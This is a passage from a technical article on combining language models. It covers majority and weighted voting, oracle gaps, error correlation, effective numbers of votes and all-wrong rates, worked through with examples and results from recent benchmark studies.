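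Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than comparing their separate confidence intervals, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose two models are each right about 70% of the time, and on 15 of 100 questions one is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 4 points, compared with 6.5 if each had answered a different set of 100 questions.

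In a large table of scores, some models will look like specialists by chance. Testing fourteen models on MMLU's 57 subjects gives 798 scores, and about 40 of them will fall outside a correct 95% interval by luck alone. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini ranked 18th at extracting topics from one dataset and 2nd on another. But the top seven models were statistically indistinguishable, and *MÖVE* attributes some of the changes in rank to chance. To avoid mistaking luck for specialization, one can look for specialists in one half of the questions and check them on the other half.

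Most of the variation between subjects may have nothing to do with specialisation. On *AcademiClaw* (2026), a set of tasks that students wrote for AI agents, six models averaged 76.9 in language and creativity and 50.6 in science and maths reasoning. The models' overall averages were much closer together, ranging from 63.1 to 71.9. The weights should depend on how far each model is above or below the panel's average in a subject, and on whether the models' order changes between subjects. The order did change in *AcademiClaw*, sometimes by a lot. On one task, moving a program from one machine-learning library to another, GPT-5.4 scored 0 and every other model scored at least 74.

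### How much models differ across subjects

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurements, from tests of 33 models on 21 datasets. Results for the twenty small models differed widely. Qwen-Coder, a programming model, solved 77% of the problems in a basic coding test but 2% of those from AIME, a maths competition. Qwen3-8B solved 62% of the coding problems and 77% of the AIME problems.

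The thirteen larger models, all from 2025, differed less, but no model was best on every dataset. GPT-5 had the best score, or tied for it, on seven of ten. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software repairs, it solved 16% and came eleventh, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 35%.

In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026), the best single small model averaged 68.0% on this benchmark. Picking the best small model for each dataset raised the average to 73.1%, so knowing the subject added about 5 points. The per-question oracle, a hypothetical rule that is right whenever at least one model is, averaged 91.6%.

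Lee's newer models show a similar pattern. An answer counts as correct here only if the model got it right in both runs. Claude Opus 5, the best single model, answered 245 of the 294 questions correctly. Using the best model for each type of task raised this to 266, and the oracle reached 274. Most of the eight questions between those two scores were coding problems, and splitting the tasks by language recovered only two of the eight.

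But Lee chose the models and scored the result on the same questions, which inflates the gain of 21 questions. Each type of task had only 42 questions, so the best of fourteen scores is usually partly luck. If fourteen models each had an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, with independent errors, the same procedure would show a gain of about 17 questions, even though none of the models was better at any type of task. Real models tend to get the same questions right, so luck probably explains fewer than 17 of the 21. Lee acknowledges that there were no separate questions for checking the result.

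A model labelled as a specialist may not be better in its own subject. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary Llama model with physics and chemistry models built from the same base. The ordinary model did better in every science subject, and its lead was largest in physics and chemistry. Prompting a model to act as a specialist may not make it one either. Tenali and colleagues sent each question to the persona for its subject and got 67.2% right, compared with 66.5% for a weighted average of all three personas, a difference well within the variation between their trials. On that panel, it was harmless to assume that each persona was equally reliable on every question.

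### Choosing the baselines

A combination rule needs something to beat. Three comparisons are useful, and each can mislead.

The first baseline is the best single model. The person running the test should choose it using data other than the test data, because the top score in a group is partly luck. If fourteen models each have a true accuracy of 80%, the best of them will typically score about 84% on a test of 294 questions. Comparing a vote with that 84% makes the vote look worse than it is, while a baseline that is too weak, such as the average model, makes it look better.

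Choosing the model on separate data does not help if that data covers the wrong subjects. In *CoEval* (2026), a panel of models graded six others in four areas. Gemini Flash came first overall but was the best choice only for legal analysis. The choice may also be arbitrary, as Lee found five different winners under ten reasonable ways of scoring the same table, with leads of at most 2.7 points. In such a case it is sensible to report how the vote compares with several of the leading models.

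The second comparison, with the per-question oracle, shows how much correct information the panel produces, but it usually overstates how much of it a rule could recover. For the three specialists, the oracle scores $1 - 0.1 \times 0.45 \times 0.45 = 0.98$, although no rule that uses only the subject and the votes can do better than 0.90. Three generalists that are right 66.7% of the time on every subject have an oracle score of 0.96. The gap between the oracle and the best single model is therefore about 30 points in both panels, though only one contains specialists.

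This gets worse as more models are added. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of ten models that are each right 10% of the time on a question. If their answers are independent, at least one is right 65.1% of the time, but a model picked in advance is right only 10% of the time.

The share of a measured gap that is due to luck varies widely. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) studied five copies of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. Chance alone reproduced 0.096 of an apparent gap of 0.113, and neither voting nor routing detectably beat a single copy. Luck explains less of the gap when the models differ. Chen took 30 answers per question from each of eleven open models, and estimated that the oracle beat the best possible choice of one model made in advance by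 0.4 points on school maths, 3.5 on harder maths and 5.1 on graduate science. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), nine models answered each of 5,000 questions ten times. When each model was scored by the majority of its ten results, the oracle stayed close to its original 82.7%, far above the best router's 68.4%.

One way to reduce the luck is to credit a question only if the same member is right in two independent attempts. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) proposes this for choosing between different ways of running one model. The rule removes only part of the luck. Under it, the three generalists would still get an oracle score of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for their majority vote.

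The gap also depends on how much the models are allowed to write. With four models on the GSM8K school maths problems, *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) measured a gap of 16.9 points at a limit of 256 tokens and 3.5 points at 4,096. Models tested under a tight limit can therefore look more complementary than they will be when allowed to write more.

Even a real gap may be impossible to close if nothing in the question shows which model will be right. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models on four benchmarks and found gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 points that remained after correcting for choosing the best model on the same data. The best router that saw only the question recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of each gap. A more realistic target than the oracle is the score from picking the best model for each subject on half of the questions and testing that choice on the other half.

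The third comparison is with one model that gets as many attempts as the panel, because a single model can also gain from extra attempts through self-consistency. If one of the three specialists answers every question three times, with independent errors, its majority answer is right 70.7% of the time. A single answer from it is right 66.7% of the time and the panel's vote 74.8%, so about half of the panel's gain comes from the extra attempts.

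Marjanović and colleagues ran this comparison with 23 models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the best model got 29.4% right with one answer, and the best majority vote over five answers from a single model got 32.2% right. A mixed panel that scored 31% would therefore beat the best single answer but not the best five-answer vote. Nearly all of their mixed panels did worse than the panel's best member did with the same number of attempts.

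The baseline and the panel should have equal budgets in money or computing time, because giving Claude Opus 5 as many calls as a panel of cheap models would make the baseline far more expensive. Lee's final scheme, which assigns one model in advance to each combination of task and language, answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while Opus answered 245 for $7.69. The settings matter too, because asking a model again doesn't help if it gives the same answer every time. Lee's Gemini 3.7 Flash answered exactly the same questions correctly in both runs.

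## Measuring how often the models are wrong together

Voting and averaging work best when the models make independent mistakes, which can be checked using the outcome table. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of the questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the table shows that both are wrong on 12%, they are wrong together three times as often as expected by chance.

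The *error correlation*, written ρ, puts this on a scale. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two models are wrong on exactly the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relation for two models with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}\,\sqrt{e_2(1-e_2)}$$

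In the example, 0.12 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so ρ is 0.5. ρ is also the ordinary correlation between the two columns of the table, with "wrong" coded as 1 and "right" as 0. For a larger panel, ρ is the average of this correlation over all pairs of models.

### The effective number of votes

The variance of an average of $N$ independent errors is $\sigma^2/N$. When the errors are correlated, each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs adds a further $\rho\sigma^2$ to the variance of the sum, so the variance of the average becomes

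$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Big(N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent voters whose average would vary by the same amount. Setting the expression equal to $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$ gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten people from one street give a pollster less information than ten people from all over the country. For nine judges with ρ = 0.391, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. As $N$ grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation any number of judges is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones.

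| Models | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.391 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few models. When the correlation between the models' errors is 0.391, going from five models to nine adds the equivalent of about 0.2 independent votes.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes an extreme case in which three trading signals from language models had a correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 effective votes. Each signal was right about 60% of the time. If they had been independent, their majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right only 59.9% of the time, no better than a single signal.

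The effective number of votes describes how much a panel's average varies, but two panels with the same value can have very different accuracy.

### A panel of nine judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, without seeing each other's labels. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two explanations. Each item already had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli counted the most common one as the right answer. Kohli chose the items in each dataset so that people mostly agreed on a third of them, were divided on another third and fell in between on the rest.

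Kohli also estimated what nine independent judges would have scored. For each judge, Kohli recorded how often it confused one label with another at each of the three difficulty levels. Kohli then simulated 10,000 votes on every item, with the judges making mistakes independently at those rates.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's vote | Best judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
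| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The vote fell short of the simulation by 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points. It matched the best judge on MNLI and scored lower on the other two datasets. Kohli picked the best judge using the same items that produced the scores, which inflates that judge's score. But with 1,000 items, this adds a point or two at most and can't explain the 6.5-point gap on SNLI.

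On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one item. The judges gave a unanimous label on 319 items, and it was correct on 90.9% of them, whereas a unanimous label from nine independent judges would be correct more than 99.9% of the time. The vote was still more accurate when the judges were unanimous, since it was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

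Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to items on which people disagree. If 45 people out of 100 chose "neither" and 40 chose "implies", a judge that answers "implies" counts as wrong, and nine judges may answer that way for the same good reason. Such items don't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same datasets.

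Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are) all left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes samples from a single model more likely to repeat the same mistake.

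Kohli then tried to reduce the shortfall by reweighting the votes. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on held-out items raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2% and left the SNLI and AlphaNLI scores unchanged. A method that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone did worse than the plain vote on MNLI (70.7%) and slightly better on AlphaNLI (89.5%). Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to the simulation on any dataset. Weights that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on a fourth dataset, RewardBench, but did worse than the plain vote on AlphaNLI.

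Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme could do much better is too strong. Putting all the weight on the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and a third of it on AlphaNLI. Finding the best judge requires questions with known answers, but so does weighting by accuracy.

### Which models share mistakes

Kohli's panel is small and includes some old models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers even older models but many more of them: 349 on one public leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 that scored résumés. On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

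This differs from ρ, which only records whether both models were wrong. Both measures matter for a vote. Suppose two of five members are right and three are wrong. If the three agree, the wrong answer wins by three to two. If they give three different wrong answers, the right one wins with two votes. On yes-or-no questions the right answer can't win with a minority of the votes, because two wrong models always agree.

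Kim and colleagues found substantial agreement on wrong answers. Models agreed more often if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. One Llama model and a version of it that could also read images gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Accurate models also agreed more often, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. If this holds for newer models, panels of the best available models, which people most want to build, may gain the least from voting.

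Part of the pattern may come from the tests. A strong model answers most fair questions correctly, so a larger share of its remaining "errors" are on questions with a wrong answer key, and every other strong model will miss those too. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of MMLU-Pro's more than 12,000 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and the study attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

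### Questions that every model gets wrong

The *all-wrong rate*, written β, is the share of questions on which every member is wrong. A rule that always returns one of the members' answers must be wrong on these questions, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β. This limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes, routers and cascades. A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence seems low.

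This limit does not apply to rules that can produce an answer none of the models ranked first. Suppose one model gives B 45%, C 40% and D 15%, while another gives B 15%, C 40% and D 45%. If C is right, both models' first choices are wrong, but the average ranks C first with 40%. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), which studies pairs of models whose probabilities are pooled, reports that such rescues hardly ever matter in practice. A model that writes a new answer after reading the others can also avoid the limit.

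The limit 1 − β is also the score of the per-question oracle, so the oracle's lead over the best single model is the most that a rule for choosing among the members' answers could gain. Only the questions that the best model gets wrong can bring a gain, and among those the all-wrong questions are lost:

$$\text{largest possible gain} = P(\text{best model wrong}) - \beta$$

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured β on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the maths test has results for all 67 models.

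| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β | 95% interval for β | Best model | Limit, 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% | 0–3% | 84.6% | 100% |

These estimates rest on very few events. One more programming problem that every model got wrong would raise β there from 7.9% to 9.5%, and a single wrong official answer would count as a failure of every model. But one person can check the official answers to 17 questions in an afternoon.

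The best model missed 54 of the 330 maths problems, but at least one other model solved 37 of those, so combining the models could gain up to 11 percentage points. Chen overstates the limit's role in describing maths and programming as tasks where it binds. The harder problem is choosing which model to trust on each question, which the routers Chen tested on a smaller pool of models could hardly ever do.

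β can also be low when the models don't know the answers, because on multiple-choice questions some of them will guess correctly. The science questions in the table come from GPQA, which offers four options per question. If all 52 models guessed at random, the chance that every one of them missed a given question would be less than one in a million. Chen therefore removed the options from 79 of the GPQA questions and asked for free answers. Every model was wrong on the same 10 questions, so β rose from about zero to 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%). The best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. A panel of five language models graded the free answers. If the graders made the same mistakes, such as rejecting correct answers with unusual wording, part of the rise would come from grading errors.

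β also depends on the size of the pool. Adding a model can only lower it, even if the model guesses, so the 5.2% for 67 models says little about a panel of three. The number to measure is β for the panel that somebody intends to use.

### Why the correlation does not settle it

Chen proves that the average correlation cannot determine β for three or more models, because different patterns of joint failure can produce the same correlation for every pair. People often use this average to decide whether to combine models. Here are two imaginary panels of three models that answer 100 questions. In both, each model is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on 10, so ρ is 0.375 for every pair.

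| Questions on which | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| all three are wrong | 0 | 10 |
| exactly two are wrong | 30 | 0 |
| exactly one is wrong | 0 | 30 |
| none is wrong | 70 | 60 |
| **Majority is right** | **70** | **90** |
| **At least one is right** | **100** | **90** |

If wrong models give the same wrong answer, voting is 10 points less accurate than any single member in panel A and 10 points more accurate in panel B. The effective number of votes doesn't predict this difference, since it is 1.7 for both panels. β doesn't predict it either, since panel A has the worse vote even though its members are never all wrong on the same question. The vote's accuracy depends on how often at least half of the members are wrong together, which can be counted from the outcome table.

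Estimates of β, the all-wrong rate, tend to be too low when they are based on correlations. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the maths results. It assumes that every AI model's chance of being right varies smoothly with one hidden factor, roughly the question's difficulty. It predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%, but the real rate was 5.2%. The prediction was accurate for pairs and got worse as the pool grew. Chen attributes this to a small group of questions that every AI model gets wrong. If 5% of questions are like that and each AI model errs independently on 16% of the rest, β is 5.4% for a panel of three and still 5% for a panel of 67. A smooth factor can't reproduce this floor, because under it every extra AI model has some chance of getting the question right.

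The same example shows that correlated errors don't necessarily put a low limit on a vote's accuracy. The pairwise correlation is about 0.21, so even a huge panel would be worth fewer than five effective votes. But on the 95% of questions that aren't impossible, each model is right 84% of the time and the models err independently, so a large panel's vote is almost always right. Its accuracy over all questions therefore approaches 95%.

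The version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for misleading questions has the same kind of limit, and Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states it exactly. Let $p(S)$ be the members' chance of being right in the circumstances $S$ that they share on a question, and assume that their errors are otherwise independent. A question is misleading if $p(S)$ is below one half, so the error rate of a very large vote on two-option questions is

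$$P\big(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

provided that $p(S)$ is never exactly one half. Shared causes that make the members less reliable, but still better than a coin flip, only mean that the vote needs more members.

Two sets of questions can have the same average accuracy and the same ρ but give different voting results. Suppose the members are right 90% of the time on half of the first set and 60% of the time on the other half. On the second set, they are right 82.5% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. The average accuracy is 75% and ρ is 0.12 in both sets, but as more members are added, the accuracy of the vote approaches 100% on the first set and 80% on the second.

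A cap therefore depends on an assumption about the hard questions, and the usual assumption builds one in. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives the limit for a model in which the shared factor follows a bell curve. If members are right with probability $p$ and their underlying scores have a correlation of $r$, a vote of unlimited size is right with probability

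$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.4$, the limit is about 80%. A bell curve always includes some questions bad enough to push every member below one half, so, as Aksu points out, under this assumption any positive correlation leaves an error that more voters cannot remove.

Real panels do seem to encounter questions that mislead their members together. Nine judges who are each right about two thirds of the time would practically never all be wrong on 51 of 1,000 items unless something in those items misled them together. For another panel, it is better to count such questions than to infer their number from ρ.

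### What voting gained and lost

Chen directly measured the effect of voting on a pool of 15 models that ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 down to cheap models such as GPT-5-nano. For each of the 455 possible trios, Chen compared the majority vote with the trio's best member. On hard questions from MMLU-Pro the vote was 10 points worse on average, and on a mixture of easier tests it was 2 points worse.

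Chen picked the best member using the same 100 to 200 questions per test that were used for scoring, so part of the loss comes from luck inflating that member's score. Much of the rest is probably due to unequal quality, since two weak models can outvote a strong one. Trios with less correlated errors didn't do reliably better. But among models of similar accuracy, a mixed trio beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

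*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a larger panel of 15 models, which answered 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, on average 87% of them picked the same wrong option. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since each question had only three wrong options.

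Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's defeat to correlated errors, but the members' quality matters too. Their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged 74.6%. The vote beat that average by 10 points and would have ranked fifth among the 15 models, so it was a good choice only for somebody who didn't know which model was best. The effect of correlation is visible in the gap between the vote's accuracy and the roughly 98% that 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would reach.

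Manrique and colleagues examined the only five of the 305 questions that every model got wrong. One referred to a resolution that the prompt didn't include. In two, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", which the models tended to avoid in favour of a concrete option. Another question was ambiguous, and the last concerned a point on which legal doctrine is divided. Adding a sixteenth model of the same kind would be unlikely to help with most of these, but attaching the missing resolution would fix the first.

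Using only strong judges removes the loss but gains little. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-model juries drawn from the five small models that were best at deciding whether an answer is correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and cost three times as much to run. Even that gain may be luck, since the jury was picked as the best of ten on the same data.

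Giving a single model different instructions might also make its mistakes more varied. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition (AIMO 3), which has 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nitarach ran an open model, gpt-oss-120b, eight times on every problem and took a vote. With the same prompt for all eight attempts, the system solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, with scores from 34 to 42. Nitarach then divided the attempts among four strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards from the constraints. Three different mixtures of these strategies scored 40, 40 and 38.

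Identical runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.7, and each mixture was run only once, so these scores neither show a gain nor rule out a small one. Three of the strategies used alone scored 36, 37 and 39, which suggests that any variety came with weaker attempts. Switching to a smaller version of the model made a much larger difference, with an average score of 31 for the same number of attempts.

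Nitarach explains the failure by arguing that the eight attempts were already uncorrelated, so different prompts had nothing to improve. The calculation behind this claim can't support it, because it estimates the correlation separately for each problem from the number of correct attempts. On any problem with both right and wrong attempts, the estimate for N attempts is −1/(N−1), or −0.143 for eight, however many were correct.

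### Choosing members that fail differently

The simplest remedy for correlated errors is to stop counting near-copies as separate voters. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, each with a shared architecture and similar training, and five belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family. On VQAv2, the largest of three tests, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Across the three tests, the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

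Bugaud's remedy is a two-stage vote. The models in each family vote among themselves, and then each family casts one vote, with more accurate families given more weight. Compared with an ordinary vote that weights each model by its accuracy, the two-stage vote changed accuracy by −0.13 points on VQAv2, −0.60 on TextVQA (where models must read text in images) and +0.16 on GQA. A version that gives strong families still more weight changed it by +0.49, −0.60 and +0.25 on the same datasets.

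The loss on TextVQA happened because the Qwen family was good at reading text, yet two families that were right less than half of the time each got their own vote. A softer rule avoids this by reducing the weights of models from large families without merging them, which roughly halves the combined weight of the five Qwen models. It also gives more weight to families with a strong member. The rule gained 0.17, 0.21 and 0.31 points.

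The larger number that Bugaud emphasises is the two-stage vote's 26% accuracy on the 2.5% of VQAv2 questions where the best model was right and the ordinary vote was wrong. But the ordinary vote scores zero on these questions by definition, so almost any other rule would do better on them. The two-stage vote also lost 1.5 points on the 48% of questions where the best model and the ordinary vote were both right and at least one other model was wrong, which cancelled the improvement.

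The reduction in model calls is more convincing. Keeping only the best model from each family gave a panel of eight that scored 86.63% on VQAv2, compared with 86.70% for all 17 models. Both panels scored 64.02% on GQA, and the smaller one scored 0.74 points lower on TextVQA. These losses are often worth accepting to cut the number of model calls by more than half.

However, family is only a rough guide to which models make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). Pairs from the same family averaged about 0.44. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Seven judges with the full panel's correlation would have given 2.09 effective votes, so the best judges shared more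 errors with one another than judges in the full panel did on average.

Even when mixing model families lowers the error correlation, it may not prevent many errors. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models and had both models in each pair judge the same claims, using a small trained classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another type of classifier, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

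The formula at the start of this section explains the small effect. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each model accepted only 15% of false claims, both would accept 6.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

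Accuracy limits the benefit of difference in another way. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* gives the largest gain that any rule for choosing between two models' answers could achieve over the better model. If the models' average accuracy is $m$ and the gap between them is $\Delta$, the limit is

$$\min(m,\, 1-m) - \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

Combining two models that are each right 80% of the time can add at most 20 points of accuracy, and only if they never fail together. With accuracies of 85% and 75%, the limit is 15 points over the better model. For the same average accuracy, each point of difference between the models lowers the limit by half a point, so the best models to combine are similar in accuracy and make different mistakes.

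The outcome table is the most direct way to find models that combine well. Fourteen models form 364 possible trios, and a program can score the majority vote of each in seconds. Luck will raise the best of 364 scores considerably, so the trio should be chosen on one half of the questions, then compared on the other half with the single model that did best on the first half. If the task has no questions with known answers, one can instead look for models that write differently from one another.

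Tieman and Markou tested a version of this with 38 models. Using the models' answers to 100 open-ended chat prompts, they measured how much better a program could compress two models' answers together than separately. Answers that follow similar patterns compress well together. They corrected for the answers' length and the characters they contained, so the measure mainly reflected the order of the text. On ten tests with unrelated questions, pairs that differed more by this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers, even when the models were equally accurate and their chat answers equally similar in meaning.

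They then scored all 501,942 possible panels of five and kept the 200 most diverse. Under their three-of-five majority rule, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of equally accurate models not picked for diversity. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4, and the rest went unanswered.

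## Giving some models more weight than others

After choosing the models, the designer can decide how much each one's vote counts. If the models make errors independently and the designer knows how accurate each one is, a short calculation gives the best set of weights.

### The best weights for independent members

Take a yes-or-no question for which both answers are equally likely in advance. If "yes" is right, the probability of the observed votes is the product of $p_i$ over the members that voted "yes" and $1-p_i$ over the members that voted "no". If "no" is right, $p_i$ and $1-p_i$ swap places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that "yes" is right:

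$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \prod_{i\,\text{voted yes}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\Bigg/ \prod_{i\,\text{voted no}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Logarithms turn the products into sums, so "yes" is the likelier answer when its voters have the larger total weight, with

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits this rule to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who proved in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes is right more often. A member with an accuracy of 0.5 gets a weight of 0, while accuracies of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 give weights of 0.85, 2.20 and 4.60. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so they don't have to add up to one. A member with an accuracy below 0.5 gets a negative weight, because its "yes" is evidence for "no".

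Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove the version for questions with $K$ options. They assume that a member that is wrong is equally likely to pick any of the $K-1$ wrong options. If option $s$ is right, each of its supporters contributes a factor of $p_i$, and every other member contributes $(1-p_i)/(K-1)$. Dividing by $(1-p_i)/(K-1)$ for every member changes all the options by the same factor, and leaves only the supporters of $s$, each with the weight

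$$w_i = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If all members are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the plain vote is the best rule.

### An example with four models

Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, three others each answer 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. In a plain vote, at least three of the four are right on 74.0% of the questions. Another 21.4% are tied, and a coin flip gets half of those right, so the vote's accuracy is 84.7%, compared with 90% for the strong model alone.

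The log-odds weights are 2.20 for the strong model and 0.85 for each of the others. The strong model therefore outweighs any two of the others (1.69) but not all three (2.54). The weighted vote is right in two cases:

- The strong model is right and at least one other agrees: $0.9 \times (1 - 0.3^3) = 0.876$.
- The strong model is wrong and the other three are right: $0.1 \times 0.7^3 = 0.034$.

The total accuracy is 0.910, one percentage point better than the strong model alone. The gain comes from cases where all three weaker models oppose the strong one, because they are right in 58.5% of those cases.

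The exact weights hardly matter here. The result is the same 0.910 whenever the strong model has more weight than two of the others combined but less than three combined, and a plain vote in which the strong model breaks ties also gives 0.910.

The weights matter more in an example from *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022), in which five members have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. An equal vote has an accuracy of 0.82. Using the accuracies themselves as weights, as the SALUS agents do with their estimated reliabilities, gives the same result, because any three members still outweigh the other two. The log-odds weights are 0.41 for each of the three weakest members, 0.85 for the next and 2.20 for the best. The best member therefore outweighs the other four together and decides every question, which raises the accuracy to 0.90.

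### When one strong member should decide

A member should decide alone when its weight is at least the sum of the others' weights. With two options, this means its odds of being right are at least the product of the others' odds. Against three members with an accuracy of 70%, the product is $(7/3)^3 \approx 12.7$, so the strong member should decide alone if its accuracy is above 92.7%.

With four options the same threshold is 99.1%. Three members are less likely to agree by accident when there are more options, so their agreement counts for more. But this assumes that members that are wrong choose different wrong options, and language models often choose the same one, as the test on Colombian law showed.

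Ai and colleagues shuffle the order of the options, which spreads the wrong votes evenly over the letters A to D but does not stop the models from picking the same wrong answer under different letters. Suppose the model with 0.9 accuracy answers C, two models with 0.7 accuracy answer B, and the last gives no usable answer. The four-option weights give B the higher total, 3.89 to 3.30, while the two-option weights give C the higher total, 2.20 to 1.69. If most wrong models choose the same option, the question is in effect a choice between two answers, so the two-option weights are better.

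### Estimating accuracy from labelled questions

The formulas use each member's true accuracy, which a test can only estimate. If a member gets $k$ of $m$ labelled questions right, the natural estimate is $k/m$. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 0.9 will typically score between 0.87 and 0.93, which gives it a weight between 1.90 and 2.59. At the upper end, the strong model in the four-model example would outweigh the other three combined and decide every question, which would lower accuracy by one percentage point.

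Small tests cause worse trouble. A member that gets 10 out of 10 right would receive an infinite weight and overrule everybody else. Berend and Kontorovich avoid this by adding imaginary results to the count:

$$w_i = \ln\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}$$

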